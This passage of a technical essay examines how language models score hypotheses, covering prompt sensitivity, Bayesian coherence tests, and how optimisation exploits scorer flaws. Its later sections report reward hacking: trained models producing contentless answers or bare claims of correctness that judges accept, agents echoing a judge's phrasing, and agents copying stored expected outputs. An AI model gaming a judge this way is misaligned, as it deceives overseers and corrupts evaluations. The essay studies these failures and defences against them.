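Using a model as a judge introduces another prompt. The judging task in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, deciding whether an answer matches a reference, is also much easier than deciding how well a hypothesis fits data. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests a task closer to the second. Models score the same recorded robot behaviour against differently worded instructions, and a paraphrase can change the verdict from success to failure. There also seems to be no simple way to write a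 stable judging prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts on features such as length, sentence structure and the role they assign to the judge, and no feature consistently raised agreement between models.

### Whether newer models are steadier

Newer models give steadier answers on many standard tests. Wu, Jiang and Aragam put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. Among the 26 models tested, newer ones tended to be more consistent on high-school statistics questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three prompting conditions on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test, and the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 changed by at most 0.2 points. But both models scored about 98 per cent or more, so their accuracy had little room to vary.

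In tests by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks by at most 0.4 points, while typos and other word-level changes lowered it by 6.5. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, but GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss from word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

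Scores on a scale look less stable than multiple-choice answers. ROBORMBENCH found that larger models in a family tended to be more sensitive to paraphrase, and that reasoning helped GPT-5.1 but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse. *AlienBench* (2026), which rates how novel models' outputs are, tested six wordings of its prompt. Across pairs of wordings, the rank correlation between the models' scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. These results make it risky to infer stable likelihoods from stable accuracy.

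### Averaging over wordings

In a gene-selection task, *When Stability Fails* (2026) found that two similar prompts could each give highly stable results over repeated runs while selecting very different genes, although the prompts also differed slightly in emphasis. Averaging out a wording effect therefore means varying the wording itself, and there are two ways to average the results over K wordings:

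average of probabilities: ln[(1/K) Σₖ p(D | wₖ)]

average of logarithms: (1/K) Σₖ ln p(D | wₖ)

For the scores in the table, averaging probabilities gives "multiples of four" a lead of 1.7 nats, and averaging logarithms gives it a lead of 2.0. Which average is better depends on why the scores differ. If the wordings suggest different meanings, averaging probabilities is correct, as with the readings of "numbers around 30". If the meanings are the same and the model adds random errors to the log-likelihood, averaging logarithms cancels the errors. Averaging probabilities would then overstate the likelihood by about σ²/2 nats for a spread of σ, assuming normally distributed errors and many wordings. A hypothesis with a spread of 2 nats would therefore gain 1.5 nats relative to one with a spread of 1.

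One misunderstood wording can distort an average of logarithms. If nine wordings have log probabilities of −12 and a clumsy tenth has −40, the average is −14.8. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the logarithm gives −12.1.

Different texts that report the same observation are alternative outcomes, so their probabilities should be added, as in surface form competition. But different wordings of a hypothesis are alternative conditions, and adding up the probability of the data under each wording would favor hypotheses that can be worded in many ways.

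Averaging also takes many model calls. Reducing R from 1.1 to 0.25 in the example would require about 20 wordings of each hypothesis with independent errors.

### Templates, calibration and training

A fixed template can cancel effects that the rival hypotheses share. In the table, "multiples of four" wins by 1.5 to 2.5 nats whenever both hypotheses have the same form. But few real theories can be put into matching sentences, and a template that suits one hypothesis may not suit another. Using only one template also makes the result repeatable without showing how much it would vary across templates.

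Calibration on neutral inputs measures a prompt's preference for certain answers. Sadrieh describes replacing the input with something empty, such as "N/A", and adjusting the probabilities so that the answers come out equally likely for that input. Suppose a prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for the empty input and 0.8 for the real one. Dividing the real input's odds of 4 by the empty input's odds of 2.33 gives corrected odds of 1.7, or a probability of 0.63. This corrects for bias from the template, but it can't measure bias from the wording of the hypothesis if the hypothesis is emptied too, because the words that cause the bias are then missing.

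Training can reduce the sensitivity itself. Sadrieh fine-tuned models on several phrasings of each instruction and found that for 57 per cent of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed the parameter in opposite directions. Methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variance per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 29 per cent, which would lower R from 1.1 to 0.8. Penalising the model when its outputs differed between phrasings made it consistent only on data similar to the training data.

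A model can also be invariant to paraphrase without being accurate. One that gives every hypothesis the same likelihood is perfectly invariant, and training on loose paraphrases could teach a model to ignore the difference between "most" and "more than half".

### Choosing the best-scoring wording

If researchers try several wordings of a hypothesis and keep the one with the highest score, random errors bias that score upward. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.25 nats, the best of 10 wordings scores 3.5 nats too high on average, and the best of 100 scores 5.6 nats too high. If they tried 100 wordings of one hypothesis and only one of its rival, a hypothesis that is really 2 nats behind would typically appear to lead by 3.6 nats, or about 38 to 1.

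Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured this effect for answers to multiple-choice questions. They scored each option by its highest-scoring wording out of up to six. For one model with a billion parameters, this raised the log-likelihood of correct answers by 1.5 nats on average and that of wrong answers by 1.8, so the two increases nearly cancelled. When they reworded only the correct answers, accuracy rose by about 8 points for that model and by 5 to 9 points for open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. Subtracting each answer's score without the question only reduced the difference between two models trained on the same material in English and Spanish from 5.3 to 4.4 points.

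A GFlowNet produces high-scoring wordings more often, rather than keeping only the best one. If the errors are the same as before and unrelated to how common each wording is, the wordings it produces would score about 5 nats too high on average. The hypothesis's total weight, summed over its wordings, would be about 13 times too large. This inflation cancels when comparing hypotheses whose errors have equal spreads. Otherwise, it favours the hypothesis that the model scores less consistently. Rewording the chosen hypothesis after the search and scoring the new versions removes the selection bias, as long as nobody then picks the best of them.

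## Whether the model's likelihoods, priors and posteriors agree

A scorer's likelihood should stay the same when someone rewords the theory. It should also fit the model's other probabilities, because the prior and the likelihood together determine the posterior. This allows a test that needs no correct answers. One gets all three numbers from the model separately, combines the prior and the likelihood by Bayes' rule, and compares the result with the model's own posterior. For two hypotheses, the comparison is simplest in log-odds:

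expected update = ln[P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)]

observed update = ln[P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D)] − ln[P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The expected and observed updates are equal if the model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model considers "powers of two" and "even numbers" equally probable and gives the data 16, 8, 2 and 64 the correct likelihood ratio of 4,800 to 1 in favour of "powers of two". After seeing the data, it gives "powers of two" a probability of 95 per cent and "even numbers" 5 per cent, which is odds of 19 to 1. The expected update is the natural log of 4,800, or 8.48 nats, but the observed update is the natural log of 19, or 2.94 nats.

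### Hypothesis first or data first

A language model can fail this test even if it predicts text perfectly, because its probabilities belong to strings. Write hD for a text that states the hypothesis and then the data, and Dh for the reverse:

p(hD) = p(h) × p(D | h)

p(Dh) = p(D) × p(h | D)

If h and D were events, both lines would give the probability that both occur, and setting them equal would yield Bayes' rule. But hD and Dh are different strings, and probability theory doesn't require them to be equally probable. The expected and observed updates agree only if the ratio p(hD)/p(Dh) is the same for both hypotheses.

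Ordinary writing habits can break this condition. Suppose texts about "even numbers" state the rule before the examples nine times as often as after them, while texts about "powers of two" use both orders equally often. A model that has learned these habits perfectly will give "powers of two" posterior odds over "even numbers" nine times as high as its prior and likelihoods imply.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* argues that a model's answers also depend on how probable they are as text, even when the question has only one correct answer. A rule with a familiar name could therefore get too high a posterior. The test doesn't detect this error if the familiar name raises the prior odds and the posterior odds by the same factor, because the factor cancels when the posterior odds are divided by the prior odds to get the observed update.

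### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran the test on token probabilities. Their dataset covers ten categories, such as novelists, each with at least five candidate answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening contexts. In one example, the prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". The posterior is the same probability when the prompt first mentions a preference for reading "social observers". The likelihood is the probability of "social observers" when the prompt names Austen first. Each number comes from a separate run of the model.

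The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates, calculated here over 6,460 comparisons. Imran and colleagues also report the gradient of the observed updates against the expected ones, which should be 1, and how often the two have the same sign. The table gives a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families they tested.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Same direction |
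| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.6 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 64% / 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 64% / 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 / 10.3 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 70% / 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 / 8.0 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 74% / 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 / 14.8 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 74% / 76% |

Larger models were more coherent. Across all models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But even with the best gradient in the table, a model would update by only 4.1 nats when the expected update was 8.48, which is equivalent to odds of 60 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1.

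Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because the average squared difference between the observed and expected updates is zero for a model that gives every token the same probability, since both updates are then always zero. A correlation avoids this problem but ignores scale. If every observed update were a tenth of the expected one, the coefficient would still be 1, so the gradient should be reported with it.

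The gradients may be low because the models update too little or because their likelihood ratios are too extreme. The candidate answers are at most three tokens long and the evidence is often much longer, so wording can add more noise to the likelihoods than to the priors and posteriors. If the posteriors were exactly right and the noise in the log-likelihood ratios had the same variance as the signal, the gradient would be 0.5 and the coefficient 0.71, close to the values for the largest Qwen model. Imran and colleagues found lower gradients when the evidence was less probable, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

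These models had been trained only to predict text, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters. The trend may not continue in much larger models or in those with further training.

### A surgeon and a nurse

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem from an earlier experiment on people. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. It then reads that the man, or in other sessions the woman, recently performed surgery, and revises its estimate. It also estimates the percentages of doctors and nurses of that person's sex who perform surgery. Each model completed 420 sessions, estimating these percentages first in some and last in others.

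In at least 99 per cent of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the posterior must be 100 per cent. When Claude gave the percentages before its posterior, all 210 posteriors were 100 per cent. When it gave them after it, the median posterior was 95 per cent.

Vitali and Banaji consider the departures from Bayes' rule minute in practice. They are small in percentage terms, but in log-odds the gap between 95 and 100 per cent is infinite. The likelihood of zero is probably the cause. If 30 per cent of doctors and 0.1 per cent of nurses performed surgery, the likelihood ratio would be 300 to 1, and equal priors would give a posterior of 99.7 per cent rather than 100.

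The effect of order also shows that answers in one conversation influence each other, so a model may look coherent because it is matching its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that stronger models were mostly coherent within a conversation, but answers from separate conversations often conflicted. The result for separate conversations is the relevant one for scoring hypotheses, which normally takes separate calls.

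In further experiments, the models rated the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had reached the same conclusion about the surgeon. They condemned the person, and did so more strongly than the people in the earlier experiment had. Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy. It suggests that a model used as a judge could give an unwelcome hypothesis a low overall rating even when the model's own likelihoods support it.

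### Updates over a long game

When the expected update is calculated from a model's own likelihoods, the model's posterior may fail to match it because the likelihoods are wrong or because the model updates badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) separates these two causes by using a game where the likelihoods are known. The opponent is one of two types, each of which plays A or B with fixed probabilities. If the first type plays A 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, each A should raise the log-odds of the first type by ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98 nats.

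Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on this game, on a version of poker and on The Chameleon. In The Chameleon, one of four players doesn't know a secret word, and the others try to identify that player from one-word clues. They measured each model's beliefs by asking for them directly and by decoding them with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict the hidden fact from the network's internal activity.

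In early rounds, updates to the decoded beliefs were much closer to Bayes' rule than updates to the stated beliefs, but both then moved further from it. The coefficient for decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action game, and by turn 3 of poker and The Chameleon. For Llama in the two-action game, the gradient started near 1 and later fell below it, so the model began to underreact. Decoded beliefs depend partly on the probe, but updates to the stated beliefs, which involve no probe, also got worse.

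One possible reason is that the model represents some evidence better than the rest. In round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest for a probe to decode from Llama's activity, and moves from the middle rounds were the hardest. If the same happens with a long list of observations, a posterior taken at the end will give too little weight to the ones in the middle.

A program can avoid this by scoring the observations and applying Bayes' rule itself. Its posterior then automatically agrees with its prior and likelihoods, even if those are poor. *Position* recommends this approach partly because it is often unclear what single Bayesian answer a pretrained model should give.

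### Training models to update

Training can also bring a model's updates closer to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) uses a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each round, the assistant learns which flight the simulated user preferred, but it is never told the user's tastes in departure time, duration, stops and price. The possible combinations of tastes are few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly, and by the final round this program picked the user's choice 81 per cent of the time. Language models without such training did considerably worse, and many stopped improving after one round.

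*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning the models. Oracle teaching treats the user's actual choices as the correct answers, while Bayesian teaching uses the program's recommendations, including its wrong ones in early rounds. Bayesian teaching worked better, probably because the program's recommendations depend only on the evidence so far, whereas the user's choices also reflect tastes that the evidence hasn't yet revealed. Models trained with Bayesian teaching agreed with the program about 80 per cent of the time, and the improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and web shopping.

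*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what the training had changed in Gemma-2 9B. The version with Bayesian teaching matched the program's recommendation 84 per cent of the time and the version with oracle teaching 69 per cent, while the original model was near chance (one third). The Bayesian version's mistakes were also closer to the program's ranking. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second-ranked option an average probability of 52 per cent and the last-ranked option 17 per cent, compared with 48 and 26 per cent for the oracle version.

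Probes could also decode the program's beliefs about the user more accurately from the Bayesian version than from the oracle version. Tsvilodub and colleagues then fed each version's decoded beliefs into the program's decision rule. The Bayesian version recommended flights about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed, but the oracle version did not use all the information in its decoded beliefs when it recommended flights.

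Bayesian teaching trains a model to imitate an exact program, and theories in prose have no such program. One would have to train the model on formal problems and hope that the skill transfers to prose. The models also learned to recommend flights rather than state likelihoods, so the results don't show that their likelihoods became more accurate.

### Which number to believe

When the three numbers disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. In the example at the start, one could restore coherence by raising the posterior from 95 to 99.98 per cent, by lowering the likelihood ratio from 4,800 to 19, or by lowering the prior for "powers of two" from 50 to 0.4 per cent. But the updates differ by 5.54 nats, so at least one of the three log ratios must be off by at least a third of that, or 1.85 nats, which is a factor of about 6.

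Experiments have found different sources of error. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models predicting flips of a biased coin broadly followed Bayes' rule, and that most deviations came from bad priors. The flips also affected the predictions more than explicit statements in the prompt about the coin's bias did, much as earlier numbers in a list can lead a scorer to depart from the stated rule.

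In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. They measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, which they call its information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristics often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation, which they take as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified. Similarly, in Murphy's forecasting test, the model's own revisions did better than Bayes' rule applied to its ratings. In such cases, replacing the model's posterior with the one its likelihoods imply makes the answer more coherent but less accurate.

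Even the probability a model gives a single hypothesis may depend on how one obtains it. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.293 on average when the probabilities were taken from the first token of the answer, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. If a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.4, the prior odds for the hypothesis are 0.43 using the first number alone, 1.5 using the second alone and 0.75 using both.

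Coherent likelihoods, priors and posteriors can still be wrong by any amount. For example, when the puck slides on, the scorer that mixes F = mv equally with ordinary physics puts the evidence against F = mv at 2 to 1 instead of 90 to 1. With equal priors, a posterior of 34 per cent for F = mv would pass the coherence test perfectly, although the correct figure is about 1 per cent.

A model can also become more coherent without learning anything new about the world. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained T5 models, an older kind of language model, on texts the models had generated, and the models' probabilities gradually became coherent. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. A coherent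 forecaster's average probability for each option should stay constant, but the model's drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Fine-tuning against this drift reduced it without lowering accuracy. Such training rewards agreement between probabilities regardless of which one changes, so it could pull an accurate posterior towards an inaccurate likelihood.

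## When search finds hypotheses that only score well

A scorer can be fairly accurate on ordinary hypotheses and still fail once a program searches for hypotheses with high scores. A hypothesis can score highly because it explains the data or because the scorer overrates it, and the search finds both kinds.

Even very rare scoring errors can matter when a sampler, such as a GFlowNet, draws hypotheses in proportion to their score. Suppose a flaw in the scorer adds 20 nats to one string in a million. This multiplies each affected string's score by about 485 million, so the sampler draws overscored strings about 485 times as often as all the others combined, other things equal. Yet a test of the scorer on 10,000 typical hypotheses has only a 1 per cent chance of including an overscored one.

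If a flaw adds g nats to the scores of a fraction f of strings, the odds of drawing a flawed string are about f × exp(g). A flaw present in one string in a million will therefore appear in most draws once it adds more than 13.8 nats. If the search keeps only the best string, the flaw's rarity gives no protection once the search finds it.

### Hypotheses that quote the data

The simplest way for a hypothesis to predict the data is to repeat them. A language model that has just read "The numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64" will give those numbers a probability close to 1, even though the sentence isn't a theory of which numbers the program accepts. The theory "powers of two" gives them a probability of only 1 in 1,296.

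Researchers who evaluate written explanations call this label leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer, while controlling for explanations that give the answer away. *RORA* (2024) found that existing measures were still highly sensitive to explanations that restated or paraphrased the answer.

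Leaks are likely when the model that proposes hypotheses is given the data, as it usually is. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning stated the final answer within its first fifth. Showing the model the answer beforehand raised this rate by 20.8 percentage points. The harm to distillation depended mostly on the model's instructions, so a prompt that asks for a general rule may prevent some of the copying.

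Penalizing text that makes the data too predictable is a poor remedy here. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) penalizes a model that rewrites questions if the rewriting makes the correct answer more predictable by more than a set factor. That is reasonable for a question, which shouldn't contain its answer. But "powers of two" should score much higher than "any number from 1 to 100", because it makes the four numbers about 77,000 times as probable.

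### What the prior removes

Adding the log-probability of the hypothesis to the score removes the gain from copying. By the chain rule, the sum is the log-probability of the hypothesis and the data as one text:

ln p(h) + ln p(D | h) = ln p(hD)

If the hypothesis is a copy of the data, its log-probability is about ln p(D) and the log-probability of the data given the hypothesis is close to zero, so the two add up to about ln p(D). The sum is the same with no hypothesis, because the first term is then zero and the log-probability of the data is ln p(D).

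The table shows this for the number game, assuming that the model gives every number from 1 to 100 the same probability when it has no hypothesis. The log priors for the two rules, −7 and −6, are invented.

| Hypothesis | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | −18.4 | −18.4 |
| "16, 8, 2, 64" | −18.4 | 0 | −18.4 |
| "Powers of two" | −7 | −7.2 | −14.2 |
| "Even numbers" | −6 | −15.6 | −21.6 |

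On likelihood alone, the hypothesis that copies the data beats "powers of two" by 1,296 to 1, but it loses by about 70 to 1 once the prior is included. "Even numbers" does worse than no hypothesis, because with only four numbers, the rule raises the likelihood by less than stating it lowers the prior. Quoting only part of the data doesn't help either, since the 16 in "powers of two, starting with 16" lowers the prior as much as it raises the likelihood.

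This works only if the model calculates the prior from a prompt that doesn't contain the data. If the prompt does contain them, a copy of the data is highly probable, so the prior barely penalizes it. The list must also be as improbable as a hypothesis as it is as data. If the prompt makes lists of examples a common kind of hypothesis, so that the prior penalizes the copy by 12 nats instead of 18.4, the copy scores higher than "powers of two". Dividing the log prior by the number of tokens has a similar effect.

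### Text that nobody can read

A string can also raise the probability of the data without quoting the data or meaning anything to a reader. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary instructions, such as a request to describe how stars form, and had the open model Vicuna-7B write 100 documents in response to each. For each instruction, they then searched for the prompt that gave its documents the highest probability, which amounts to searching for a hypothesis by scoring tokens.

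GPT-4 read the documents and suggested a readable prompt, then an automatic search changed the prompt's tokens to raise its score. The resulting prompts were generally unintelligible, but 92 per cent of them matched the original instruction's effect on Vicuna more closely than GPT-4's suggestions did. In one example, the documents' log-probability was on average 14.0 nats lower under GPT-4's prompt than under the original, but only 4.3 nats lower under the unreadable one.

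The original instruction still scored best, but only because Vicuna had written the documents in response to it. On average, no other prompt can give a model's own output a higher log-probability than the prompt that produced it. Real observations don't come from the model that scores them, so a true theory has no such advantage over unreadable text.

The prior penalizes unreadable text, but that penalty applies only once per hypothesis, while the gain in likelihood adds up over every observation. For fifteen tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, the penalty is about 156 nats. The difference in the example above was 9.7 nats per document, so 17 documents are enough to outweigh it. Melamed and colleagues also tried penalizing text that isn't fluent. The resulting prompts did worse than those from the unrestricted search, but still beat GPT-4's suggestions 81 per cent of the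 time.

A search can exploit the prior itself, because the most probable text under a language model is often bad. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes an experiment in which exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty text. In *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), Yoshida and Goyal found that LLaMA-7B's most probable output can also be degenerate in various ways. They argue that a tiny amount of repetitive noise in the training text is enough to cause this, because the noise concentrates its probability on a few strings while good sentences share theirs among a vast number of alternatives.

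Sampling mostly avoids this problem. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence in its held-out data. Between 7 and 29 per cent of the sentences, depending on the dataset, had at least one empty translation, but for those sentences only about one in the 1,000 was empty. Sampling doesn't protect against the 20-nat flaw, however, because the strings with that flaw have most of the total weight.

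### Text that pleases a judge

If the score comes from a judge, fluent text can exploit it, and the prior offers little protection because it assigns fluent text a high probability. A search can also exploit judges' ordinary biases, such as a preference for long answers. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that explanations written by a model sway how plausible both people and models find an answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that revise themselves to raise a judge's score. One successful revision matched the judge's phrasing and added no content.

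A vague hypothesis scores better when the judge fills in what it leaves out. *Debate as Reward* (2026) used a judge to train a model to propose scientific ideas. Some outputs omitted the idea and led the judge to write one in its own reasoning. This was one of many exploits in a project that tried more than fifty judging prompts. Similarly, given the hypothesis "the numbers follow a special pattern", a judge could itself notice that the numbers are powers of two and credit the hypothesis with the discovery.

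A hypothesis can also contain text aimed at the judge, such as an assurance that it is correct. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges of mathematics on 14 kinds of answer with no mathematical content, including stray symbols, gibberish and bare claims of correctness. One judge was 97.9 per cent accurate on ordinary answers but accepted each of two contentless answers on more than 60 per cent of problems.

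### How the score and the truth come apart

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard early study of this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judgment and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model's answers against an imitation, the fixed model's score at first rose with the square root of the divergence from the original language model, then levelled off or fell.

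Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the imitation and K is the permitted divergence in nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Searching beyond about ln M nats therefore doesn't increase the true reward and may reduce it. When the search picks the best of N candidates, K is about ln N − 1, so N should grow roughly in proportion to M. In the theory, the achievable gain grows slowly with more data, rising by about 40 per cent when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000.

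The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as imitations. The formula fitted well, although for the smallest imitation it did no better than growth with ln M itself. The formula held both for picking the best candidate and for reweighting candidates by the exponential of their score, which is close to what a posterior sampler does. It assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, so for theories stated in natural language it offers an analogy, not a way to calculate a limit.

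When the judge is a language model, the damage depends heavily on which judge is used. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to solve school mathematics problems, using rewards from a judge that was not given the correct answers. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters on held-out problems, before and after 150 training steps.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
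| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The wrong solutions that the judges accepted looked like ordinary ones. In one, every step was right except the last sum. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised a larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but didn't detectably improve this smaller model. The training method may therefore explain why accuracy stayed flat under the best judge, while the drops under the weaker judges suggest a problem with those judges.

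Lyu and colleagues asked which flaw such training exploits first. For each kind of contentless answer, they multiplied the rate at which the untrained model produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In 12 of their 36 main runs, one kind of contentless answer or another took over, and the first to do so always had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only 6 of those 12. With further training, answers that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the first. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether training would exploit it.

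These runs started from models that Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned to produce the contentless answers. Without that step, only 19 of 174,760 answers were contentless, and no kind of contentless answer became dominant within 300 training steps. Each run generated 76,800 answers, so a flaw that occurs once in a million answers would have had about a 7 per cent chance of appearing. The figure of 485 to 1 applies to a perfectly trained sampler, and real training may stop long before the model produces the flaw.

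Selection can also yield truer hypotheses. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), a pre-registered study on two machine-learning benchmarks, found that choosing among hypotheses written by a language model improved their truth by more than a panel of language models had predicted.

### Rewarding a change of belief

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) searches for hypotheses whose test results change how likely a model rates them to be true. GPT-4o proposes a hypothesis about a dataset and answers several times whether it is true. The system then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis, and GPT-4o answers again with the results in its prompt. The counts of its answers give a distribution over the probability that the data support the hypothesis. With 8 "true" answers out of 10 before the test and 1 out of 10 after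 it, the distribution's mean falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Because the mean crosses one half, the system treats the hypothesis as a surprise. A tree search then devotes more of its budget to branches that have produced surprises.

Over 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this search found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods given the same reward. People with scientific training found 67 per cent of its surprises surprising. That share was 11 to 21 per cent when the search instead used GPT-4o's direct ratings of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was. The result of running a test seems to be a much better guide than the model's opinion of the hypothesis.

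Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, found that AutoDiscovery still rewards hypotheses that follow from earlier findings, because the system compares each result with what the model believed before the search began. When they put the 25 most similar earlier findings in the prompt before asking the model for its prior, the number of surprises fell by 37.5 per cent. Neuroscience experts judged earlier findings informative for 29.5 per cent of the surprises they examined, and social science experts for 25 per cent.

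Using the corrected surprise as the reward made almost no difference to how many genuine surprises the search found, but changing which hypotheses it tested helped. The new version skips a hypothesis if earlier findings already shift the model's belief by more than 0.2, prefers hypotheses unlike those already tested, and removes near-duplicates. Together these changes raised the number of corrected surprises by 30.6 per cent over the old search, and by 13.4 per cent over the old search with duplicates removed. The same model, with the same method of retrieving earlier findings, both filtered the hypotheses and counted the surprises, so part of the gain may come from optimizing the measure.

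### Defences

Held-out data expose hypotheses that merely copy the data the search has seen. Suppose the search sees 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the researcher holds back 32. The hypothesis "powers of two" gives 32 a probability of 1/6, while a copied list of the first four numbers gives no reason to expect it. Unreadable text that mimics the effect of a real instruction would still pass this test, because it affects new documents too. So would text that sways a judge regardless of the data. Held-out data also lose their value if the search keeps consulting them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judging prompt tuned on 15 software directories agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on those directories, but only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

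Combining scorers works if they have different flaws. Suppose two scorers each overrate a different one-in-a-million set of strings by 20 nats. With either scorer alone, the odds of drawing an overrated string are 485 to 1 in favour. Averaging their log scores halves the gain to 10 nats, which makes the odds about 23 to 1 against. But different models can share a flaw. Melamed and colleagues gave Vicuna's unreadable prompts to 14 models, and in 13 of them more than half of the prompts drew responses that fully answered the original instruction. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites evidence that such prompts can also transfer to much larger models.

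Compiling the hypothesis into a program prevents persuasive wording from affecting the likelihood directly, though the wording may still affect the translation. The program can copy the data by accepting only the four observed numbers, so it needs a prior that penalizes listing them. It might also return probabilities that add up to more than 1, but running it on every number from 1 to 100 would reveal this. The program must also have no access to the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that, in early tests without such isolation, found stored results and copied the expected output.

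Blocking known exploits one at a time is less reliable. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of contentless answer by rule, another took over in all four runs. Capping each observation's effect can delay an exploit. If a rating can favour a hypothesis by at most 21 to 1, as in Murphy's forecasting system, a hypothesis that exploits a flaw in the ratings and has a prior probability of one in a million needs at least five observations to dominate.

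Limiting the search protects against flaws nobody has identified, but it also restricts what the search can discover. A search of 10,000 random candidates has a 1 per cent chance of finding a one-in-a-million flaw, and the same chance of finding a correct theory that the model proposes equally rarely.

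## Tests against a known correct answer

Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong, so a stronger test compares them with a known correct answer. Such a test can check whether the likelihood is right, whether the model combines given likelihoods correctly, or whether the true hypothesis gets the highest probability.

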